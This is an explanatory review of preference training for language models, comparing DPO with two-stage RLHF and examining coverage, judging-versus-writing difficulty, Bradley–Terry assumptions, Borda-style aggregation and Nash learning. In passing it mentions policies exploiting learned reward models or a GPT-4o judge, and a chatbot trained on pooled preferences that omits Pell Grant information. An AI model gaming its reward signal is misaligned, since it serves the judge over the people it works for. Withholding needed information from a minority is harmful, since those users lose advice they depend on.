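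For A, B and C, this takes two rounds. The reference model's average reward is 0.7, so the first round removes A and leaves B and C at 60% and 40%. The average is then 1.4, so the second round removes B. The value of β makes no difference. When the reward only marks answers as right or wrong, the same procedure removes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in the reference model's proportions, which is what many developers want for mathematics. With graded rewards, it ends in the single-response policy that *Beyond RLHF* set out to avoid. Haldar and colleagues also propose a hybrid that trains on preference data at the same time, and report that it reduced exploitation of a learned reward model in safety training.

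## The view that all preference training is maximum likelihood

In most comparisons, including the summarisation experiments in *Beyond RLHF*, methods that score a policy's own samples with a reward model do better than DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that this should be surprising, because both approaches start from the same preference data and use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model under which the recorded preferences are most probable. DPO applies it to the policy directly, while two-stage RLHF applies it to a reward model and then derives a policy from that. Under idealised conditions the extra step makes no difference, so any advantage must come from a condition that fails in practice.

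### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

Every policy defines a reward model, because the log-probability of a response can serve as its score:

r_π(y) = log π(y) = Σ log π(next token | text so far).

Swamy and colleagues call this a local reward model because it is a sum over tokens. An ordinary reward model is global, since it gives the finished response a single score. If we ignore the reference model for now, offline training searches a class of policies Π for the one whose local rewards best predict people's choices under the Bradley–Terry model.

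Two-stage RLHF first searches a class of reward models ℛ for the one that best predicts the preference data, r̂. It then searches a class of policies Π for the one that maximises E[r̂] + H(π), where the entropy H replaces the KL penalty and β is 1. With no restriction on the policy, the optimum is proportional to e^r̂. If Π doesn't contain that distribution, the best available policy is the one with the smallest reverse KL divergence from it.

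Each step is a projection, which finds the member of a class closest to a given target. Maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL divergence from the data to the model, so offline methods project the data onto policies in one step. RLHF first projects the data onto reward models by forward KL, then projects the result onto policies by reverse KL.

The equivalence theorem assumes that ℛ contains exactly the local rewards of the policies in Π, and that both stages find exact optima. The two methods first minimise the same loss over the same functions, so the best reward model is r̂ = log π̂, where π̂ is the best offline policy. The reinforcement learning step then finds the policy proportional to e^r̂, which is π̂. A second version of the theorem shows that RLHF matches DPO when both use a reference model. This version also assumes that Π contains the best of all possible policies, both for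 DPO's loss and for the loss without a reference model.

The theorem holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage. But when many policies fit the data equally well, it guarantees only that the two methods have the same set of optima, and doesn't determine which one a training run will find. For instance, if the comparisons in the three-response example leave out C, both methods have some optimal policies that produce C often and some that produce it rarely. If the classes differ, either method can perform better, as *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows.

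The equivalence also applies only to ways of fitting preference data, not to all reinforcement learning. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, training on a right-or-wrong reward maximises p, whereas maximum likelihood would maximise log p. Raising p from 1% to 2% is the same gain in p as raising it from 50% to 51%, but about 35 times the gain in log p. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* describes ordinary reinforcement learning as a lower-order approximation to the likelihood objective, and proposes a method that approaches that objective as the number of samples grows.

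### Why a reward model should not help

Swamy and colleagues also draw on the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory that no calculation on a dataset can increase the information it carries about its source. A reward model is calculated from a dataset of people's preferences, so it can lose information about those preferences but cannot gain any. Sampling new responses adds no information either, because the reward model labels them rather than a person. With unlimited computing power, a developer could work out the optimal policy for a reward model without drawing any samples.

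The inequality limits how much information is available, but not how well a learner uses it. A student may learn more from a good summary than from the full transcript, even though the summary contains less information. Online training could therefore still do better by making the comparisons easier to learn from.

### Controlled comparisons on summarisation

To look for the cause, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on the TL;DR summarisation data, changing as little as possible between the two approaches. Every policy used the DPO loss with the same settings. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy, with one extra layer to produce a score, and learned from the same comparisons. In the online runs, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones.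 These runs were "online" only in the sense that the policy trained on its own initial samples, since it wrote all the summaries before training began.

The table shows the percentage of the resulting summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones. Each figure covers three training runs and comes from a revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

| Training | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
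| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO led by about six points at both sizes when training started from the same model and ran for the same number of steps. An online round after offline DPO also beat a second offline pass. It also improved a likelihood objective with an explicit KL penalty, which suggests that the policies weren't just exploiting GPT-4o's preferences.

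Swamy and colleagues then considered possible causes. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) had concluded in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that sampling from the current policy is valuable in itself. Swamy and colleagues dispute this with the data-processing argument, which has the same limit here.

Offline training may also be worse at keeping the policy near the reference model, as *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) argued. Swamy and colleagues reply that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not close the gap, that SimPO does well without a reference model, and that all their runs used the same regulariser. The last point is weaker than it looks, because DPO's implicit penalty averages over the training responses and so restrains a policy trained on its own samples more directly than one trained on other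 models' summaries.

Online data might make optimisation easier. Redundant samples could help a policy just as extra digits make a Sudoku quicker to solve, even when the original digits already determine the answer. The team tested this by adding prompts from the fine-tuning dataset, which nearly tripled the online training set but barely changed the win rate.

Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The TL;DR comparisons include summaries from many models, so the team replaced them with pairs written by the fine-tuned model and labelled by GPT-4o. An online round still improved the offline DPO model, but online DPO starting from the fine-tuned model now only roughly matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since both methods trained on samples from the same model and only the labels differed. But if the advantage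 came from learning a reward model first, that step should have helped here too. The tie therefore suggests that much of the six-point lead came from training the policy on its own samples.

Finally, reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar responses. On held-out comparisons, the global reward model predicted choices best, followed by a local one without a reference model, and then DPO's implicit reward. The order was the same when each model was used to pick the best of many new samples. Reward models do generalise better, but it is still unclear why they are also better on familiar data, given that they share a starting checkpoint and training data with the policies.

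### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding a route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. Swamy and colleagues propose that preferences over text have the same structure, which they call a generation–verification gap.

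Their mathematics shows where the extra difficulty comes from. At the optimum of E[r] + H(π), the probability of the next token a after a partial response s is proportional to e^Q(s,a), where

Q(s,a) = log Σ e^r(y), summed over all complete responses y that begin with s and a.

A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token as if it had added up the scores of every possible continuation. DPO's loss resembles the loss used to train a reward model, but fitting it means learning the token-level value function Q, because the policy's token probabilities determine its implicit reward.

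This alone doesn't explain why the reward model needs less data, since both networks are the same size and can represent equally complicated functions. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they can learn complicated ones. RLHF would then find a simple reward and return its optimal policy, while offline training has to search all policies. They prove that maximum likelihood restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards gives the same answer as RLHF, if Π contains those policies. Nobody has a direct way to impose this restriction on offline training. The comparison of error bounds in *Beyond RLHF* also relies on rewards being simpler than policies.

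Some evidence supports the premise for summarisation. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters selected summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as one with 6.9 billion parameters. A larger reward model didn't help a small policy either, although a larger policy did produce better summaries.

The hypothesis also predicts that the online advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The team tested this in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

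- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens, a policy has little planning to do. An online round raised the offline DPO model's win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with a rise from 49.7% to 59.3% for full-length summaries.
- **Matching a hidden reference.** ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A perfect judge would have to know the hidden summary, and could then simply copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, an online round after it scored 0.352, and a second offline pass scored 0.358.

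Both results fit the prediction, but each change affected more than the difficulty of judging. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better and fresh samples add less. With ROUGE-L, the reward model had to predict a score that depends on a text it was never given. A poor reward model would make online training useless no matter how hard the summaries were to write.

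The theory also predicts that the gap should close with unlimited comparisons, because the policy would eventually learn everything it needs from them. When the team varied the fraction of the dataset used for training, the gap stayed roughly constant. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for the gap to close, which is possible but leaves the prediction untested.

The NVIDIA experiments of Sun and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this explanation, because DPO did far better in them than online training against a reward model learned from the same preferences. General chat may be harder to judge than summaries, but without a separate measure of that difficulty, the hypothesis is consistent with either result.

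### The coverage explanation

Song and colleagues look instead at which policies the data can rule out. Suppose the reference model generated the responses in the dataset. Global coverage then requires π(y)/π_ref(y) to be at most C_global for every policy π, while local coverage requires a bound, C_local, only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

Let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. Up to constant factors, DPO falls short of the best value of the KL-regularised objective by at most C_global √ε, and RLHF by at most C_local √ε. If global coverage fails, DPO has no guarantee.

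A calculation similar to their counterexample shows why. Suppose the reference model produces two equally good responses half the time each and never produces a third, and β is 1. A policy that produces each of the first two 45.2% of the time has implicit rewards for them that are only 0.1 too low, so ε is 0.01. But the remaining 9.5% of its probability goes to the third response, which makes its KL divergence from the reference model infinite. Real language models give every response some probability. If the reference model produced the third response once in a billion times, the divergence would be about 1.7 nats, and the policy would still produce an untested response almost a tenth of the time.

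For RLHF to produce this policy, the reward model would have to score the third response more than 18 points above the others. If scores were limited to between −5 and 5, the optimal policy would write that response at most about twice in 100,000 attempts. Song and colleagues' proof depends on such a limit, and they note that the same counterexample would also apply to RLHF if the reward model were unbounded. They consider the limit realistic because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards.

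Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorem does not conflict with Song and colleagues' result, because the theorem assumes that reward models and policies represent the same rewards, while Song and colleagues limit the reward models but not DPO's implicit rewards. Their explanations of the online advantage are similar in that RLHF benefits from a restricted set of rewards, which are simple in Swamy and colleagues' account and bounded in Song and colleagues'.

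The guarantee for RLHF may be weak in practice. It requires local coverage up to a KL divergence of 2R′/β, where R′ is the largest score in absolute value. With scores between −5 and 5 and β = 0.1, this limit is 100 nats. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the coverage constant can grow exponentially with the divergence.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already given a simpler example. When the data contain a single comparison between two responses, any policy that gives the loser zero probability minimizes DPO's loss, even one that writes the winner 10% of the time and an unseen response 90% of the time. The paper proves that PPO's solutions are a proper subset of DPO's, but the policy in this example falls outside PPO's solutions only if the reference model gives the unseen response zero probability.

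Song and colleagues based an algorithm, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), on the coverage explanation. It trains on the fixed comparisons with DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty estimated on the policy's own samples. These samples need no labels, so HyPO can be used to test whether better regularisation is enough without a reward model.

| TL;DR summaries | Win rate, 1.4B | KL, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B | KL, 2.8B |
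|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 | 50.5 | 49.0 |

HyPO improved both measures and also did better than DPO on general chat. Its win rates were still below PPO's, so weak regularisation seems to account for only part of the gap. Tuning also matters, since Swamy and colleagues' offline DPO reached a 49.7% win rate at 1.4 billion parameters after extensive tuning, although a different GPT-4 model judged it.

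Training a policy on its own samples may also keep it close to its starting point without an explicit penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) found that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples favours solutions with a small KL divergence from the original model, while supervised fine-tuning can reach solutions far from it. The comparison doesn't include DPO, but the same tendency could help online preference training.

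### The comparisons of 2024

Tang and colleagues trained T5 language models on four preference datasets, using a larger preference model in place of human judges. Both online and offline runs used the IPO loss, but only the online policy kept generating new responses during training. Online training generally won more often at the same KL divergence, and its best results beat the best offline results on all four datasets, even though the team tuned the offline runs more.

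They then saved every response and label from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. Although the new policy saw the same data as the online one, it did little better than with the original dataset. They concluded that coverage alone could not explain the gap. However, training on the shuffled data nearly matched online training on chatbot conversations, and did match it when the loss only imitated the winning responses. The difference also shrank with larger policies on two of three tasks.

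This experiment does not refute Song and colleagues' theorem. The shuffled data cover the policies that the online run passed through, but an offline run can drift towards others, and the theorem requires the data to cover those too.

Another of Tang and colleagues' findings fits poorly with the maximum-likelihood view. When used as classifiers, offline policies picked the preferred response in 60–70% of the dataset's pairs, while online policies did no better than chance. But the online policies wrote better responses. The gains from continuous online training in these experiments therefore did not come from finding a policy that fits the original comparisons well.

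Xu and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on larger models. In dialogue, GPT-4 rated PPO's response better 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. Repeated rounds of DPO on fresh, reward-labelled samples narrowed the gap to 36% for PPO and 28% for DPO. In a safety task, 55% of DPO's responses were safe when its starting model had been trained on a different kind of data from the preference dataset. Fine-tuning that model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the figure to 72%, which suggests that the mismatch between model and data was part of the problem. PPO reached 99.5% without this step.

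On competition-level programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 9.1% within five attempts after PPO, 3.7% after DPO on its own samples, and 3.9% before either kind of training. Automatic tests supplied the reward, so PPO's lead here cannot come from learning a simple reward model. But an early version of PPO solved only 1.1%, and the improvement came from larger batches and other refinements. The results therefore reflect how well the methods were implemented and tuned as much as the difference between the two theories. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the methods on many more datasets and tests, and varied the reward model and the training prompts.

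### How fresh the samples need to be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the policy generated new training responses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and on general instructions, where an existing reward model scored the responses. The table shows accuracy on a mathematics test and scores on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

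| Method | New responses | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 100 steps | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 5 steps | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | every step | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | every step | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

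Occasional updates gave most of the benefit, and choosing between DPO and GRPO mattered much less than choosing between old and new samples. Offline DPO in this table resembles what Swamy and colleagues call online, since the policy trains on a single batch of its own initial samples. The baseline here is therefore roughly their online method, and training on newer samples adds more than 20 points on AlpacaEval 2.

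The difference between judging and writing cannot explain that gain, because every method used the same judge and none learned a reward model from the comparisons. Fresh samples must have some value of their own, though it may come from their variety rather than their closeness to the current policy. The chat runs used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, or about 47 passes over the data. An offline run of that length would have seen the same responses in every pass.

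Fresh samples are useful only if some of them are good. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), online reinforcement learning scored 32.5% on school mathematics with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, slightly below the best offline methods, while using 46 times the resources. With 1.5 billion parameters it scored 58.0%, against 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 49.8% for DPO. The paper attributes the reversal to the larger model's ability to write enough correct solutions to learn from. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, likewise describes online preference training as limited by what the model already produces. The equivalence and coverage theorems leave out this limit because they assume that training reaches its target policy.

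### An experiment to separate the explanations

Most of these studies changed the responses and the source of the labels together. A more decisive experiment would vary them independently, using four groups. The training responses would come from either a fixed dataset or the current policy, and the policy would learn either directly from a judge's labels or from a reward model fitted to those labels. All four groups would need the same starting model, loss, and number of judge labels, training pairs and updates.

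If judging is easier to learn than writing, the reward model should help whether or not the policy wrote the responses. The policy's own responses should help with or without a reward model if coverage is the cause. In Swamy and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o labels, which covers part of this design, adding a reward model made little difference when both methods used the fine-tuned model's own samples. This result favours the coverage explanation for the first round of training.

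The experiment could also vary how hard responses are to judge while keeping their length fixed, which the two-word test did not do. An artificial judge could apply rules ranging from simple to complicated, with enough labels at each level to keep the reward model equally accurate. If the judging hypothesis is right, the online advantage should shrink as the rules approach the complexity of the best policy. If the advantage stayed the same, coverage would be the better explanation.

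## Can one reward score represent human preferences?

Unlike an artificial judge programmed to follow one rule, people disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier answers. But the four views usually assume that all these judgements come from a single Bradley–Terry reward. This assumption has four parts, and most results need only some of them.

| Part | Meaning | What depends on it |
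|---|---|---|
| Single scale | Each response has one score, whatever its rival | The idea that there is a correct reward to recover |
| Transitivity | If most people prefer x to y and y to z, most prefer x to z | The existence of a best response that best-of-n or a low β could find |
| Logistic noise | σ converts score gaps into preference rates | Recovery of the ideal model in *Beyond RLHF*; the match between RLHF and the log-odds version of ΨPO |
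| Pooling | One score can stand for all annotators | Any claim that a higher reward means more satisfied users |

The equivalence between DPO and two-stage RLHF holds without any of the four assumptions, since both methods use the best-fitting reward even if it doesn't describe how people choose. The Bayesian view requires only a reward, which can come from any source.

### Order and size

Suppose people prefer x to y 70% of the time and y to z 70% of the time. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on choice theory, distinguishes several forms of transitivity. The weak form requires people to prefer x to z at least half the time, and the strong form at least 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model goes further and predicts 84%. Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses normal instead of logistic noise, predicts 85%. The shape of the noise matters mainly when preferences are nearly unanimous,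 which is also where IPO differs most from DPO.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry model from assumptions about annotators. Each response has a fixed utility, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between an annotator's biases toward the two responses follows a logistic distribution across annotators. All the randomness then comes from which annotator sees the pair. The same formula also describes a single person whose judgement fluctuates.

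"Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling" argues that a reward model doesn't have to satisfy the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model to be useful. To pick the best response, it only has to put responses in the right order, and any increasing transformation of the true reward does that. The paper therefore proposes training an ordinary classifier instead, and compares the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs.

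The argument works for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking, but not for the KL-regularised optimum. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, squaring the rewards to 0, 1 and 4 preserves their order, but at β = 1 it raises the probability of the best response from 53% to 89%. Tuning β by trial and error can correct for uniform scaling of the rewards, but not for a transformation like this one, which changes their relative spacing.

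### Average wins decide the order

Pooling can even rank responses in a different order from the one most annotators chose. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three new responses A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and the data contain equal numbers of each comparison. The best-fitting rewards are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, which puts B above A even though 60% of annotators prefer A to B.

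| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first | Prediction of the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted reward is highest for B, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. If the reference model produces all three responses equally often and β = 0.1, the RLHF-trained model produces B about 95% of the time.

This happens because the best fit matches each response's total number of wins. B wins 70% of its comparisons on average, A 60% and C 20%. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted rewards always rank responses by average win rate when annotators compare all pairs equally often. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points for each place in a voter's ranking.

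B may well be the better choice here, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of annotators rank A last. If each step down the ranking lowers utility by the same amount for everyone, B has the higher average utility, but if the majority love A and are nearly indifferent between B and C, A has the higher average. Both cases produce the same comparisons, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such data, however much there is. They also show that the Borda count does recover it when disagreement acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response.

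Their example of a failure is a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on comparisons pooled from all users teaches the chatbot to omit the grants, which saves most users a little time but seriously harms the low-income students who need the information.

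The Borda count has two other awkward properties. The result depends on which pairs people compare. If annotators in the example compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would come first. Annotators can also gain by lying. If the 60% group pretended to prefer C to B, average wins would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, so A, the group's favourite, would come first.

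### Cycles and the Nash alternative

Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, every response wins half the time, so the fitted rewards are equal. The reward-tilted distribution is then identical to the reference model at every β, so RLHF has no effect even with unlimited data.

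The data contain information that this reward discards. If the reference model writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, people would prefer a policy that always writes C to the reference model 53% of the time. But they would prefer a policy that always writes B to the one that always writes C 67% of the time, and they would prefer A to B and C to A at the same rate.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different goal. They replace the reward model with a preference model P(y ≻ y′), which takes two responses and estimates how often people prefer the first. Averaging over the responses of two policies gives P(π ≻ π′), the rate at which people prefer one policy to the other. The objective is

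max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

This defines a game between two policies. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Because the game is symmetric, people prefer the equilibrium policy to any rival at least half the time. No reward-based method offers that guarantee for arbitrary preferences. In the symmetric cycle, the equilibrium policy produces each response a third of the time.

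Munos and colleagues keep the policy near the reference model by subtracting τ KL(π‖π_ref) from the first player's payoff and adding the corresponding term for the rival's policy. The game then has exactly one equilibrium. With the reference model above and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C are about 46%, 24% and 30%.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeatedly improves the policy against a mixture of itself and the reference model, so it doesn't need to store old policies. After T updates, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). At τ = 0.1, this guarantees an error below 0.01 nats after about 80,000 updates. Each update requires exact win rates for every possible response. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies policies with shared parameters, which are closer to language models. It proves that a simple self-play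 method, equivalent to online IPO, converges. Its analysis also suggests that the method may be unstable, so the paper adds a stabilising step.

Another advantage of a preference model over a reward model is that, with enough data, its results don't depend on which pairs people compared, because it estimates each win rate separately.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better. In their example, three types of people together produce a preference cycle, and one type is slightly rarer than the others. Without a KL penalty, a model trained with RLHF always gives the same response, and a slight change in how common the types are can switch it entirely to another, while the equilibrium barely changes. However, adding a penalty removes most of this difference between the methods. If the types make up 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8% of people, RLHF with β =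 0.1 and a reference model that gives the three responses equal probability produces them 44%, 24% and 32% of the time.

The equilibrium policy can also accommodate a minority less than RLHF does. In the 60–40 example, 60% of people prefer A to each alternative, so without a penalty the equilibrium policy produces only A, which 40% of people rank last. The equilibrium depends on how many people prefer a response, but not on how strongly they prefer it.

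In the summarisation experiments, the best version of Nash-MD won 59.8% of comparisons with RLHF, as judged by a large language model. Plain self-play won 48.9% against RLHF, and a policy trained only to beat the fine-tuned model won 14.8%. Munos and colleagues say that these experiments illustrate the method and do not establish its superiority. Nash-MD and RLHF relied on different learned models, and the team did little tuning.

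### How badly RLHF can serve the average user

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, has a way to measure what a method loses by using comparisons instead of utilities. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply it to RLHF. Each user gives every response a utility u between 0 and 1, and chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry model:

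P(x preferred to y) = σ( s( u(x) − u(y) ) ).

The number s sets how reliably choices follow utility. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the KL weight.) A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method does achieve, for the worst possible population and unlimited data. If each user supplies one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

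D = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is greater than D but at most D².

| s | Chance of choosing utility 1 over utility 0 | D | D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss occurs because σ flattens out as preferences get stronger. In an example with s = 5, a fifth of users give one response a utility of 1 and all others 0, while the rest give that response 0 and all others 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50, so the data cannot distinguish that response from the others, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their choices only four times as far from 50%. *The Sign Estimator*, which proposes a different way to combine feedback, likewise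 concludes that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

Limiting KL divergence makes RLHF's worst case much worse, because distortion can then grow exponentially with s. In an example modelled on the proof by Gölz and colleagues, s = 10 and almost everyone gives response A a utility of 0.1, B 0 and C 1, while three people in 10,000 give B 1 and both A and C 0. A's average utility is more than 300 times B's. But if nearly all the comparisons involve C, B gets a higher reward than A, because B beats C 0.035% of the time, compared with 0.027% for A. If the reference model almost never writes C, the KL limit rules C out and RLHF chooses B.

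The strongest theoretical argument for Nash learning is that its distortion is at most D in all these settings, which is the best possible guarantee. The proof compares the equilibrium policy directly with the best policy inside the KL limit, so errors about responses outside the limit don't weaken the guarantee.

These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires comparison data that differ greatly from the reference model's responses. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how badly RLHF can perform when the reference model supplies the data. At s = 2 and without a KL limit, RLHF achieves at least 58% of the best average utility for any population.

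The results also apply to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fit a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, so the top-ranked model may serve the average user worse than a lower-ranked one. Such rankings can also be statistically fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing a few votes can change the order at the top.

### What pairwise labels cannot reveal

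Developers could avoid pooling by training a separate model for each type of annotator, but they may not be able to identify the types from anonymous comparisons. Suppose half of all annotators have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for three responses and the other half have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Every comparison would split 50–50, as it would if everyone chose at random.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses opposed types like these to prove that one comparison per person cannot identify the distribution of preferences, even with infinitely many people, but that asking people to pick the best of three responses can. In the example, people would pick the middle response 24% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose at random. The general result, which comes from econometrics, assumes that rewards are a weighted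 sum of known features, that the responses vary enough in those features, and that annotators' types don't affect which responses they see.

Many varied comparisons from the same person also work, although the number required grows with the number of features. Raheja and Pochhi therefore overstate the result when they say rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

The impossibility also weakens if the number of types is known to be small. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairwise data identify a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types, except in rare special cases. According to the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), this requires at least five items and comparisons between every pair of them. Language-model datasets usually compare each response only once, so they don't meet this requirement.

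It is also unclear whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. The InstructGPT labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Agreement would be about that high if each labeller independently had an 84% chance of picking the more popular response, or if 84% of labellers always picked it and 16% never did. Asking each labeller the same question twice would distinguish these cases, because the two answers would match about 73% of the time in the first case and always in the second. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) adds the possibility that people have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. It proves that binary labels alone cannot support decisions that depend on which explanation is right, and analyses what developers gain from repeating questions and letting labellers abstain.

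Small additions to the data can help even when they don't allow full identification. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) aims to learn the average reward across types. It shows that two labels from the same person are enough to estimate how much people differ on a comparison and to approximately correct DPO. No practical estimator can do this with anonymous data. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) recovers the population's average preference from choices and response times, since people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. Its proof assumes that all annotators are equally cautious, which may not hold in practice.

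### How large the violations are

People's preferences could violate the Bradley–Terry model in all these ways, but too rarely to matter. Intransitivity is the hardest violation to measure. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, cites reports of it in psychology and e-sports, and points out that failing to detect a violation is not evidence of transitivity. Toyoda's test starts from the hypothesis that transitivity fails and looks for evidence against it. If the observed majorities among three responses are all 60% and form a consistent order, confirming transitivity at the 5% level takes about 105 comparisons of each pair. Standard preference datasets have far too few comparisons per pair for such a test.

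*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if labellers' rankings are random, a cycle (majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A) becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. With three labellers and three responses, the chance is 1 in 18. Mathematical models of disagreement like this one don't establish how common cycles are in practice, because real labellers share many standards. A cycle among mediocre responses also does little harm if one good response beats them all.

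*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that language models' choices were more intransitive than a single score with random noise could explain, in every combination of model and dataset it tested. This matters to developers who use language models as judges, but it is weak evidence about human preferences.

The violations can be statistically clear and still small. In the experiments by Munos and colleagues, the judge preferred RLHF to the policy trained only to beat the fine-tuned model 85.2% of the time, and preferred that policy to the fine-tuned model 94.3% of the time. From these figures, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that RLHF should beat the fine-tuned model 99.0% of the time, and it did. The same calculation is less accurate for the best Nash policy, predicting a 90% win rate against the policy trained only to beat the fine-tuned model,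 when the actual rate was 84%. The results also contain a cycle between RLHF, self-play and an averaged policy, but each won by only about 51% to 49%, which could easily be chance. These figures average over many prompts, which may hide larger violations on individual ones.

Pooling different people's preferences can also reduce accuracy only slightly. InstructGPT's reward models were only about three percentage points less accurate at predicting the choices of labellers outside their training data than the choices of labellers in it. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated annotators from opinion polls in four countries and compared one DPO model trained on the pooled data with separate models for each country.

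| Simulated annotators | Pooled model's accuracy | Separate model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 68.1% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia | 73.2% | 74.0% |
| Mexico | 75.4% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Personality 1 | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Personality 2, its opposite | 51.2% | 77.3% |

The differences between countries are small, partly because the simulation picked each losing answer at random, which makes many comparisons easy. The last two rows come from a second experiment with invented personalities, two of which were exact opposites. The pooled model did little better than guessing in that experiment.

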